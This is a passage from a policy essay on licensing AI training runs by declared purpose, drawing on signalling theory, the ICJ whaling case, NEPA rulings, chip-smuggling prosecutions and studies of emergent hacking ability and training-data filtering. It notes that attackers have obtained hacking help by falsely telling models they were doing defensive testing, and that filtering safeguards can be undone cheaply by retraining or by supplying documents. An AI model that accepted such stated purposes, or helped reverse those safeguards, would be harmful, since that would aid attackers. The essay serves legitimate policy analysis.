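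But a cruder system can work, in which developers report only "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The authority gives 0.15 to the first group and 0.65 to the second, the average benefit in each range. A developer at exactly 0.3 would like to receive 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so no developer gains by switching groups. If developers wanted 0.25 more than the authority thought right, the authority would learn nothing even from this system.

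Stated purposes are harder to trust in licensing, because a licence is either granted or refused and nearly every applicant wants it granted. If the words "medical research" are enough to get one, applicants of every kind will use them. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* slides, a sender and receiver with the same interests can communicate everything, while messages from a sender whose interests are directly opposed to the receiver's are no more informative than babbling. So the value of a declared purpose depends on what the authority does with it. Developers would probably answer honestly if officials asked about purpose only to plan their own staffing, but that would be little evidence that they would stay honest once a licence depended on their answers.

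Most lies carry some penalty, if only the risk of embarrassment. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* covers cases between cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, and disclosures that people can withhold but cannot falsify. In Kartik's model, people exaggerate, listeners discount what they hear, and those with the strongest claims all say the same thing, a pattern familiar from job references.

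The authority can do better by paying to check the stated purpose. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) studies people whose wealth is private unless somebody pays to verify it. The model helps to explain why so much lending takes the form of ordinary debt. A lender needs to inspect a borrower's books only when the borrower says it can't repay in full, because a dishonest borrower would want to make that claim.

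A licensing authority could limit its checks in the same way. If a developer applies to train a general-purpose model and accepts all the usual safeguards, it gains nothing from its stated purpose, so officials don't need to check that purpose. They can focus on applicants whose stated purpose would get them a faster decision, lighter safeguards or a licence that others can't get.

### How large a penalty has to be

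Checking deters false claims only if the developer expects to lose by making one. Let *G* be the gain from a false claim, *p* the probability that the authority detects it, and *F* the fine. If a developer keeps the gain only when it escapes detection, lying has an expected value of

(1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *F*.

A false claim about purpose has a negative expected value for the developer only if the fine, *F*, is greater than *G* × (1 − *p*) / *p*, where *G* is the value of the claim if it goes undetected and *p* is the chance of detection. If a false claim is worth $1 billion and the authority has a one in ten chance of detecting it, the fine must exceed $1 billion × 0.9 / 0.1, or $9 billion.

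Most maximum fines are much lower. The EU caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, which would be $1.5 billion for a company with a turnover of $50 billion. A fine of that size deters a lie worth $1 billion to the company only if the probability of detection is above 0.4.

That calculation also assumes that the authority can take the gain away. It can withdraw a licence, but by then the developer may have sold the model's services for a year, learned how to train the next one and overtaken a rival. If the developer keeps the whole gain even when caught, the fine has to exceed *G* / *p*:

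| Probability of detection | Fine needed if detection removes the $1 billion gain | Fine needed if the developer keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $9 billion | $10 billion |
| 0.25 | $3 billion | $4 billion |
| 0.4 | $1.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 0.5 | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| 0.8 | $0.25 billion | $1.25 billion |

In the second case, the $1.5 billion fine works only if the authority catches two out of every three false claims. The real figure for most developers would lie between the two columns.

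A fine based on turnover is an especially weak deterrent for a young company. A start-up with almost no revenue could gain $1 billion in market value from a licence. The EU's alternative maximum fine of €15 million would deter it only if the chance of detection were about 98 per cent. A company that has spent its investors' money on chips may also be unable to pay a large fine.

Several weak checks can add up to a fairly strong one. If each audit has a one in ten chance of exposing a false claim, five independent audits have a combined chance of 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 per cent. That would be just enough in the $1.5 billion case. But audits are rarely independent, because documents that mislead one auditor will probably mislead the next. Having different people check different kinds of evidence would be better.

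An authority can also threaten penalties other than fines. A frontier developer that needs a new licence several times a year would lose far more from a two-year ban on applications than from most fines. But the authority may not dare to impose such a ban on a company whose models are used to run hospitals and government offices, and the company will know this. Criminal liability for the executive who signs the form may be a more credible threat, because the authority can prosecute one person without shutting down a service.

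### Research whaling and the test of reasonable design

The most carefully reasoned test of a stated purpose comes from a dispute about whaling. The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts those whales from its catch limits. In 1982 the member countries agreed to suspend commercial whaling. The suspension took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and in the next season Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. A larger programme, JARPA II, followed in 2005. Its main stated aims were to monitor the Antarctic ecosystem and to model how whale species compete for food. The meat went on sale in Japan, as the convention allows.

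Australia sued Japan in 2010, and the International Court of Justice gave its judgment in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014). Australia had evidence of Japan's motive. In 1983 a Japanese official had described the government's goal as ensuring that "our whaling can continue in some form or another". In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which people prize as sashimi.

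The judges asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims. They did not rest their decision on motive. They reasoned that governments often pursue several goals at once, so an official's wish to keep the whaling fleet busy would not stop a programme from being scientific. They also declined to define scientific research or judge whether Japan's research questions were important. They held that the "research objectives alone must be sufficient to justify the programme", and that Japan could not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

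The programme's own figures then did much of the damage:

| Species | Target for each season | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in the first season, then 505 and 551; down to 103 by 2012–13 |
| Fin whale | 50, after a two-year trial | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback whale | 50, after a two-year trial | None |

Japan had roughly doubled its minke target from the first programme, and justified the increase by the need to study competition among minke, fin and humpback whales. But it caught no humpbacks, after a request from the chair of the International Whaling Commission, and its main ship could not haul larger whales on board. By Japan's own calculations, even 50 fin whales a year would have been too few for the research. Japan calculated the minke sample over six years and the samples for the other two species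 over twelve, and gave two different reasons for this in court. Its own expert called the six-year period arbitrary.

Japan blamed the low minke catches on a fire aboard ship and on sabotage by anti-whaling activists. The judges accepted that sabotage might have contributed, but noted that catches had already fallen well below target before the attacks Japan described. Japan also argued that it could still get useful results from fewer whales. This probably hurt its case, because it suggested that the research had never required 850 whales.

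Japan killed about 3,600 minke whales under JARPA II but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, one based on seven whales and the other on two, and neither dealt with the programme's stated objectives. The International Court of Justice found that the programme broadly involved scientific research, but held by twelve votes to four that it was not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

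An AI authority could use the Court's approach and ask whether somebody who wanted only the stated result would have planned a training run of this size, with this data and these staff. It would not have to prove that a chief executive secretly wanted to sell advertising. The approach also allows for mixed motives, which nearly every company has.

The main difficulty is timing, because some of the best evidence, the catches and the publications, existed only after the programme had run for years. The judgment came more than eight years after Japan issued the first JARPA II permits, while a training run may last a few months. Still, some evidence was available at the start. In its research plan of March 2005, Japan barely explained why it needed 850 minke whales, and 63 scientists declined to join the whaling commission's review of the plan because the commission had not finished assessing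 the first programme. An authority that required a detailed justification of scale before granting a licence could have spotted the weak justification in 2005.

Applicants also learn what they are being tested on. Japan designed a new Antarctic programme with a target of 333 minke whales and caught 333 in its first season, 2015–16. The new design may have been better science, or it may only have been easier to defend in court. Japan left the convention in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

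### Purposes that only one project can meet

Japan's research aims were broad enough to justify almost any catch. An applicant can also describe its purpose so narrowly that only its own project can meet it. American courts are familiar with this tactic from cases under the National Environmental Policy Act. The Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study the reasonable alternatives before they approve a project with large environmental effects. The project's purpose determines which alternatives are reasonable.

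In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam Sugar Creek, one of the last free-flowing streams in the south of the state, to supply water to the city and a neighbouring rural water district. The Corps treated the purpose as finding a single source for both, so it never studied supplying them separately. One obvious option was an existing pipeline from the Rend Lake reservoir, which passed within seven miles of Marion's treatment plant, whereas Sugar Creek was twelve miles away.

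In *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Corps argued before the Seventh Circuit appeal court that it had to accept Marion's definition of the project's purpose because Marion was going to build the dam. The judges disagreed. They said the general goal was to supply water, and the Corps had to consider other ways of doing that. They accepted that one lake might well be the best answer, but said nobody could know until the Corps had tested that assumption. They ordered the lower court to cancel the permit, eight years after the city had first proposed the dam.

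An earlier case, the D.C. Circuit's *Citizens Against Burlington, Inc. v. Busey* (1991), had gone the other way. Burlington Air Express, a freight carrier, wanted to leave its hangar in Fort Wayne, Indiana. It looked at 17 sites in four states and picked Toledo, Ohio, whose port authority then applied to expand the airport. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) studied only two options in depth: approving the expansion and doing nothing.

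According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the majority accepted that the FAA's goal was to help launch a cargo hub in Toledo and so help the city's economy. An airport in another city could hardly do that. But the majority also said that agencies must not define their objectives so narrowly that only one option is left, which makes the result hard to understand.

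Judge James Buckley dissented. Burlington's consultants had recommended Toledo as a matter of overall business judgement, without saying that it was the only workable site, and their report was confidential. Burlington had admitted that it would have preferred to stay in Fort Wayne, which had offered a less attractive funding package. Buckley argued that officials had a duty to be sceptical of statements from the party that stood to benefit, though he did not accuse the company of dishonesty. The *Simmons* judges later quoted him with approval.

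All the judges in the Toledo case agreed on one smaller failure, that the port authority had chosen the consultant who prepared the environmental study when the rules required the FAA to choose. The court considered the mistake harmless and only made the consultant disclose any conflict of interest. The same mistake would be more serious in AI licensing, where a handful of developers might provide most of an auditor's income.

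A narrow purpose is as useful to an applicant as ever, because the statute now asks for alternatives that are feasible and "meet the purpose and need of the proposal", as quoted in Wedeking (2025), *The U.S. Supreme Court Tames the NEPA Beast*. The Corps replaced its older procedures in July 2025 with *Procedures for Implementing NEPA; Processing of Department of the Army Permits* (U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, 2025). Under *Purpose and need*, the applicant's goals must inform the definition, but the district engineer exercises independent judgement. The Corps already had a rule about independent judgement at the time of *Simmons*, and its officials still accepted Marion's version of the purpose.

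Courts have also become less willing to intervene. In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah. The Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025) explains that the decision gives agencies more discretion and narrows what judges can review. *One Year After Seven County* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale's survey of dozens of later rulings, finds that agencies won over 80 per cent of them. Even so, a federal court in Alaska ruled against the Forest Service because it had built its own growth forecasts into a project's purpose, which effectively settled the outcome in advance.

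Applicants could use the same trick on the sample purpose clause in the previous section, which refuses a licence if an available model would serve the purpose adequately. A developer could say that it needs a model for summarising heart patients' notes inside its own hospital software, in its own format, and no rival's model would qualify. Officials should apply the remedy in *Simmons* by restating the purpose as a general goal, here summarising medical notes, and then checking which existing models can do it. They would sometimes choose the wrong level of generality, but an applicant has an incentive to define the purpose too narrowly.

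### Cartoons as education

American television stations satisfied a purpose test without saying anything plainly false. The Children's Television Act of 1990 required the FCC to consider, when renewing a station's licence, whether the station had served children's educational needs. The FCC's first definition of educational programming covered any programme that furthered a child's positive development "in any respect".

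In 1992 the Center for Media Education, an advocacy group, read a sample of television stations' license renewal applications. One station said that *The Jetsons*, a cartoon about a family with a robot maid, taught children about life in the twenty-first century. Another claimed credit for the themes of social consciousness and responsibility in *Bucky O'Hare*, in which a rabbit in a spaceship fights evil toads. The FCC could hardly prosecute anybody for such a claim, because the rabbit did, in a sense, act responsibly.

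The FCC tightened the rule in 1996. A station could expect routine approval of its children's programming if it broadcast three hours a week of "core" educational programmes. Each had to last at least half an hour, air at a regular weekly time between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m., and have education as a significant purpose. The station also had to state each programme's educational objective in writing and identify the programme to viewers as educational.

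Anybody with a television and a clock can check whether a station meets most of these requirements. The public label was probably the cleverest part, because it let parents and campaigners see claims that stations had previously made only in official files. In 2007 Univision, a Spanish-language broadcaster, agreed to pay $24 million after its stations counted a soap opera about twin girls who swap identities as educational. The company needed the FCC's approval at the time for its sale to a group of investors for about $12 billion. The payment was 0.2 per cent of the sale price, and a long delay to the sale would have cost much more.

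The rule did less to improve the programmes. A 2008 study for the advocacy group Children Now rated only about one in eight of the educational episodes it examined as highly educational. Stations met the requirements the FCC could count, but "significant purpose" remained a matter of opinion. The FCC loosened the rules in 2019, partly because children had many other things to watch.

An AI authority could also set measurable requirements, such as a minimum share of computing time for medical work, but it should expect developers to do the minimum needed to meet them. Publishing the declared purpose would help, since customers, rivals and former employees may know things that officials do not.

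### False statements about AI chips

False statements of purpose are already a problem in the AI industry. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, so sellers and officials often ask buyers who will use the chips, where and for what. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud for allegedly telling suppliers, falsely, that servers would go only to authorised end users. The government valued the servers at about $390 million.

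In August 2025 American prosecutors charged two people in California with sending chips to China without licences. An invoice for about $28 million named a customer in Singapore, but a US official there could not find the company at its stated address or confirm that the chips had arrived. In another case that year, prosecutors said that a Florida company whose name suggested an estate agency had never dealt in property and was a front for buying chips. A Houston company and its owner pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a scheme that involved at least $160 million of chips and false shipping papers.

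In the largest case, brought in March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with diverting servers to China through a company in South-East Asia that had bought about $2.5 billion worth. The prosecutors allege that the group set out thousands of dummy servers for inspectors to see while the real ones went elsewhere. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

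These cases include only the schemes that investigators discovered, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. The maximum civil penalty can reach twice the value of the transaction, which matches the gains better than a share of turnover would. If a smuggler makes a profit of 20 per cent on each sale, and loses it when caught, that penalty deters as long as the chance of detection is above 0.2 / 2.2, or about 9 per cent. Individuals also risk up to 20 years in prison. The many people who allegedly went ahead seem to have either thought detection very unlikely or not calculated the risk.

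Chips are easier to inspect than training runs. They have serial numbers and an inspector can switch them on, but a developer's purpose can't be physically examined. People also lie to AI models about their purpose, and attackers have gotten help with real break-ins by telling a model that they were doing defensive security testing.

### Evidence about a training run

Suppose a company applies for a licence to train a model for medicine and drug discovery. It plans the run described earlier, with 20 trillion tokens of text and about $67 million of computing. Officials could follow the judges in the whaling case and ask whether the plan is reasonable for that aim, using evidence about data, staff, budget and buyers.

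Pretraining data may reveal little about whether a model is really meant for medicine. PubMed Central, the main free archive of biomedical papers, holds roughly 10 million articles. At 8,000 tokens each, they come to 80 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the planned total. That small share does not show that the company is lying, because an honest medical developer would also want a great deal of general text to teach the model language and reasoning. The tasks for reinforcement learning should reveal more, since the developer has to choose them and often pays specialists to write and score them. If most of those tasks concern online shopping, officials have good reason to doubt the stated purpose.

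Staff are easy to count, but hiring them for show is fairly cheap. Forty biologists at $250,000 each would cost $10 million a year, which is 1 per cent of the $1 billion gain in the earlier example. Officials would learn more by finding out what the biologists do. They could interview some biologists without a manager present and ask who decides when the model is good enough and which test results that person looks at.

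The budget allows the closest comparison with the whaling case. Before training a large model, developers usually train small ones to predict how performance will improve with scale. The company should have such predictions for its medical tests. If they show scores levelling off at a tenth of the planned computation, the other nine tenths must be for something else, and the company should have to explain what. Drug discovery also needs laboratories to make and test the compounds that a model suggests, so a company that plans to spend $67 million on training and nothing on laboratories has an output problem much like Japan's.

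Buyers are probably the best evidence because the applicant doesn't control them. Officials can ask for draft contracts with hospitals or drug companies and then contact those customers. The chip cases show why officials should also confirm that each customer exists and does the business it claims to do. Many applicants won't have customers before training, but they will usually have told investors where the revenue is supposed to come from. Officials can compare those documents with the application at little cost. An applicant that has promised medicine to the authority and advertising to its investors has misled one of them, and investors can sue.

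A company could arrange any one of these facts to suit its application, but it would be harder to arrange all of them consistently, particularly if a false claim needs customers and dozens of employees to cooperate. Once the training run has started, technical checks on the computation can add evidence.

Even a good set of checks will flag some honest applicants. Suppose the authority receives 20 applications a year that claim a favoured purpose, and 4 of the claims are false. If its checks flag 60 per cent of the false claims and 10 per cent of the true ones, they will flag 2.4 false claims and 1.6 true ones in an average year. Two in five of the flagged applicants would be telling the truth. Officials should therefore ask flagged applicants to explain the mismatch. If the explanation is poor but officials can't prove a lie, they can withhold the special treatment and let the company apply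 on the same terms as everyone else.

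## Checking whether a declared purpose limits what the model can do

Officials may be satisfied that a company applying to train a medical model wants to treat disease, but they still won't know what else the model will be able to do. Medical papers would be a tiny share of the training data, and the model would also learn from the rest. The declared purpose limits what the model can do only if something in the training keeps it from learning other abilities.

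### Why training produces unplanned abilities

Pretraining covers no particular subject and doesn't separate useful abilities from dangerous ones. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, write that large-scale pretraining gives models capabilities "essentially indiscriminately", and that later training mostly brings out those they already have. A model can learn an ability from very little text. Radford and others trained GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model, on English documents, and it learned some basic French from short French phrases that happened to appear in a few of them.

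Developers choose the tasks for reinforcement learning, so that stage is more targeted, but the skills still carry over to other uses. To repair a program, a model has to read unfamiliar code, work out what the programmer assumed and look for cases where the assumption is wrong. An attacker does the same work until the last step, which is to exploit the flaw rather than fix it.

A flaw in FFmpeg, which nearly every major video service uses, shows how close fixing software is to attacking it. FFmpeg numbers the slices that make up each video frame and records the numbers in a table, where the value 65,535 also means "no slice here". Real video has only a handful of slices per frame, so the two meanings never clashed in ordinary use, and testers missed the flaw for 16 years until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found it. Anyone who wants to fix the flaw or use it to crash the program has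 to notice that the two meanings can clash.

### Hacking ability from better programming

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it said that it had not explicitly trained the model to hack and that the model's hacking abilities had "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy" (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*).

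Only a month earlier, Anthropic had written that Claude Opus 4.6, then its best model, was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working attack by morning.

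Only Anthropic can see how it trained the model, and the word "explicitly" leaves room for some security exercises among the ordinary programming tasks. But the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, confirmed that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it access. Even if Anthropic did include such exercises, a company applying for a licence to train "a programming assistant" would have described the model truthfully.

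Anthropic did not offer Mythos Preview to the general public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Microsoft and Cisco, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Since October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access to Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic checks users' purposes because the models are equally useful for attack and defence.

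### Breaking a signature scheme with mathematics

The same model, Mythos Preview, also produced a result in an even more innocent field. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the model found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a mathematical method that lets a computer check that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand future quantum computers, and had survived two years of expert review.

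The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that nobody had used before. For the smallest version of the scheme, it cut the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as secure as people had thought, which removes much of HAWK's appeal. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

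The researcher who guided the model had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. Anthropic attributes the attack on HAWK to the same ability that has let recent models solve open problems in pure mathematics. "Advancing mathematics" is about as harmless a purpose as an applicant could declare, yet a model trained for it might well be able to break codes. The attack did good because nobody was using HAWK yet and a standards contest exists to find such weaknesses, but the next scheme a model breaks may already be protecting bank accounts.

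### Toxic molecules from drug-discovery software

Narrow systems can cross the same line. The drug-discovery software that proposed some 40,000 toxic molecules belonged to Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company. Its researchers ran the exercise for a Swiss conference on how new technology might affect chemical and biological weapons, and published the results in 2022 (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*).

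In less than six hours, the software generated candidates that included the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. Analytics India Magazine notes that the training data had not included these nerve agents. Fabio Urbina, who led the work, told Scientific American in *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* that it "wasn't any different from something we had done before". An inspector watching the researchers might therefore have seen nothing unusual.

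These were only predictions. Turning a list of molecules into a weapon would take much more work, and anyone who tried would still have to get past chemical weapons law. But the worry has since spread from specialist software to general-purpose models. In 2025 Anthropic tightened its protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training obtain or make such weapons, and OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT Agent. Some developers of biological models have started to leave dangerous material out of their training data.

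### Building a purpose into the training data

That practice gives supporters of purpose-based licences their best reply. If a company says its model is for medicine, the authority could require it to remove text about weapons from the training data. The model would then lack knowledge of weapons even if users wanted to use it for that purpose.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested the idea by training several language models from scratch on different versions of the same data. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and processed 550 billion tokens, so each run took about

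6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

which is about 440 times below the EU's threshold. They wanted to keep out biological knowledge that might help someone make a weapon, and measured it with harmless questions on related subjects. A program searched every document for a list of technical terms. The strictest filter removed any document with at least two of them, about 8 per cent of the main training set. A gentler version used a second program to rescue harmless documents from the last stage of training.

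Before any further training, the filtered models did no better than guessing on the hardest form of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not suffer. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the forbidden subjects. Within a few hundred steps, such training usually defeats safeguards that developers add after the original training, but the filtering withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Further training on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards.

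But when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models answered almost as well as unfiltered ones. This is a serious gap, because many current models can search the web. A safeguard called circuit breaking closed the gap by scrambling a model's internal processing of dangerous material, but none of the defences worked against further training combined with supplied documents. Filtering also seems to do little against bad behaviour such as abusive language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but not on general tendencies.

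They also concede that 10,000 steps is not many. A later group of researchers, whose work on protein models appears below, estimated that an attacker who already has suitable text could undo the filter with under $100 of computing. Getting that text may be harder, since the harmless test materials alone cost more than $200,000 to make.

Rathi and Radford filtered more finely, by removing individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep the rest of biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. When they removed whole documents, the equivalent figure was about a 30th. The filtered models scored close to chance on medical exam questions, and one answered a patient's question by saying that "Bone cysts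 are a type of bacteria". They also lost a little knowledge of the rest of biology. Filtering medicine had a greater effect on larger models, which is encouraging, though nobody has published a comparable experiment on a frontier model.

Filtering training data for hacking is harder than filtering it for medicine or biological weapons, which have vocabularies that a filter can look for. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to beneficial ones, and gives offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. If Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview is right, a filter that prevented hacking would have to remove so much programming material that the model could no longer program well.

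Developers can also restrict a model through its design. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) is part of a line of research that tries to confine knowledge of a sensitive subject to a small, separate group of parameters during training. The developer can then remove those parameters and offer the reduced model to the public, while trusted users get the full one. This suits a subject like virology, which vaccine researchers need. But the full model still exists on the developer's computers, where someone could steal it.

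### Biological models without viral data

Several developers of specialist biological models already filter their training data. Evo 2, a model of DNA, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people, other animals or plants. EvolutionaryScale filtered the data for the public version of ESM3 in much the same way.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that the filter on Evo 2's training data was weaker than it looked. A little further training restored some of the missing knowledge, though much less of it for viruses only distantly related to those in the new data. The researchers could also detect some useful signals in the model without retraining it. Similarly, *ViroBench* (2026) reports that another DNA model was highly competitive at classifying viruses even though it was trained on no viral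 sequences. A possible explanation is that the genomes of ordinary organisms contain remnants of old viral infections, which a filter based on labels would not remove.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison. The team, some of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. The filtered models did worse on viral proteins and about as well on everything else, and the gap on viral proteins widened as the models grew. But even for the largest model, about $80 of computing closed the gap, using less than 0.5% of the computation needed to train the model originally.

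Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the models predict the properties of viral proteins, but no accepted test connects that ability to helping someone cause an outbreak. Most of the relevant protein data is public, so an attacker would not have to collect it. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses from the training data, the models got worse mostly at predictions about those groups, which suggests that controlling access to the most dangerous data could help.

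Filtering the training data offers fairly good protection while the model stays as its developer trained it, but little once somebody with the right data can retrain it. A published model therefore should not get a lighter licence because of what its developer left out of the data. The case for a lighter licence is better when the model stays on well-guarded computers, although the developer can also do the $80 retraining.

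### When a purpose becomes a capability limit

Once a developer has used training data or model design to limit a model to its declared purpose, the authority can test whether the model lacks the dangerous ability and no longer needs to consider the purpose. Two companies whose models score equally low on the same test of that ability should get the same licensing decision, whatever purpose each declared.

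Such a test can have a definite pass mark. One that O'Brien and colleagues used has 868 questions with four options each. A model that knows nothing gets 217 right on average, with a standard deviation of

√(868 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 12.8.

A model that was only guessing would score above 243 about one time in forty, so the authority could investigate any model that did so but supposedly lacked the knowledge being tested. The questions must be chosen carefully, though, because always choosing the longest answer in the original version of this test scored 46 per cent, nearly twice what guessing should give. O'Brien and colleagues had to remove the questions that other models could answer from the options alone.

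Testers also have to try hard to find an ability before they conclude that it is missing. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to improve on known attacks against a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, the model at first found nothing and replied that the task was impossible. After a few messages of encouragement and several days of work, it found an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

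For a filtered model, trying hard would mean repeating the test with relevant documents supplied. If outsiders will have access to the parameters, the authority should also test the model after a fixed amount of further training on the forbidden subject. The *Deep Ignorance* models would look safe on the plain test but not with documents supplied, so such a model might be acceptable only without web search.

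Many purposes can't be enforced by limiting the model's abilities, because no separate ability corresponds to them. A model that can write a leaflet persuading parents to vaccinate their children can also write an advertisement for shoes, and removing its ability to persuade would prevent both. An authority that wants to allow only the leaflet therefore has to rely on the developer's promise or on controls over how people use the finished model.

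### The 2023 threshold for biological sequences

American law briefly had a reporting rule that depended on the kind of data a model was trained on. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data", meaning the strings of letters that describe DNA, RNA and proteins, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The developer's aim did not matter, so a company that designed enzymes for washing powder would have had to report on the same terms as one that designed vaccines.

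A separate threshold made sense because specialist biological models are much smaller than frontier models. ESM3 was about ten times over the lower threshold but far below the general one. The order only required a report, but a licensing law could use the same kind of threshold.

The weak word in the rule was "primarily". Take the example model from earlier, with 400 billion active parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text, and add one trillion tokens of biological sequences. The computation spent on the sequences alone would be

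6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹² = 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 24 times the lower threshold. But sequences would make up less than 5 per cent of the data, so the lower threshold would not apply. The whole run would come to about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is below the general threshold too, and the company would have had nothing to report. A better rule would count the computation spent on biological sequences, whatever else the model learned from.

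The order would also not have covered the software that proposed nerve agents, which worked on small molecules rather than sequences. It treated a model trained without data on dangerous viruses the same as one trained with it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before there was much evidence of how it worked in practice. A drafter who revives the idea could offer faster decisions to developers who leave out listed viral data, as long as they keep the parameters secure and the authority can test the finished model.

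## Estimating capability before the run starts

The main difficulty with a capability-based training licence is that it depends on a forecast, because the model does not exist yet. Researchers can forecast some things about a model quite well, but they cannot do this for most dangerous skills.

### What scaling laws predict

Developers forecast a large run from small ones. Suppose a company trains three models of increasing size and measures the pretraining loss of each, which is its average error in predicting text:

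| Training computation (FLOP) | Loss |
|---|---|
| 10²² | 1.00 |
| 10²³ | 0.90 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.82 |

The first tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.10 and the second by 0.08, or four fifths as much. If the pattern continues, the next increase will lower it by 0.064, to about 0.756. Researchers write this pattern as

*L* = *E* + *k* × *C*^(−*α*),

where *L* is the loss, *C* is the computation and *E* is a floor that the loss approaches but never reaches. The company estimates *E*, *k* and *α* from its small runs. Here *E* is 0.50 and *α* is about 0.1, so the example run of 4.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP should end with a loss of about 0.72. The figures are invented, but this kind of forecast usually works well for loss.

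Predicting capability from smaller models works less well for particular skills. A hacking task might have ten steps, all of which must go right. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 70 per cent per step it succeeds 3 per cent of the time, and at 90 per cent per step, 35 per cent. The underlying skill improves steadily, but anyone who counts only completed tasks will see almost no successes in the small models and then a sudden jump.

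*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), a paper from Stanford University, offers a partial solution. The researchers gave small models hints so that they could get some questions right, and studied how scores rose with the amount of help. Using models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, they forecast how a model trained with a thousand times more compute would do on a set of school mathematics problems. The larger model scored 25.9 per cent. The hinted forecast was within 3 percentage points, while the standard forecast was 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOP to the standard forecast only reduced its error to 12 points. Across three tests and a wider range of models, hints cut the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

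Underestimating a model's capability is the more dangerous error for a licensing authority, because it leads officials to approve a model they would otherwise have refused. Hints help reduce this error, but the tests covered mathematics and difficult academic questions, so someone would still have to show that the method works for hacking or virology.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports that, on the benchmark it examined, forecasts were reliable only if the largest small model was trained with at least about a hundredth of the final run's computation. For the example run, that model would cost about $670,000. An authority could reasonably require a company that plans to spend $67 million to train one.

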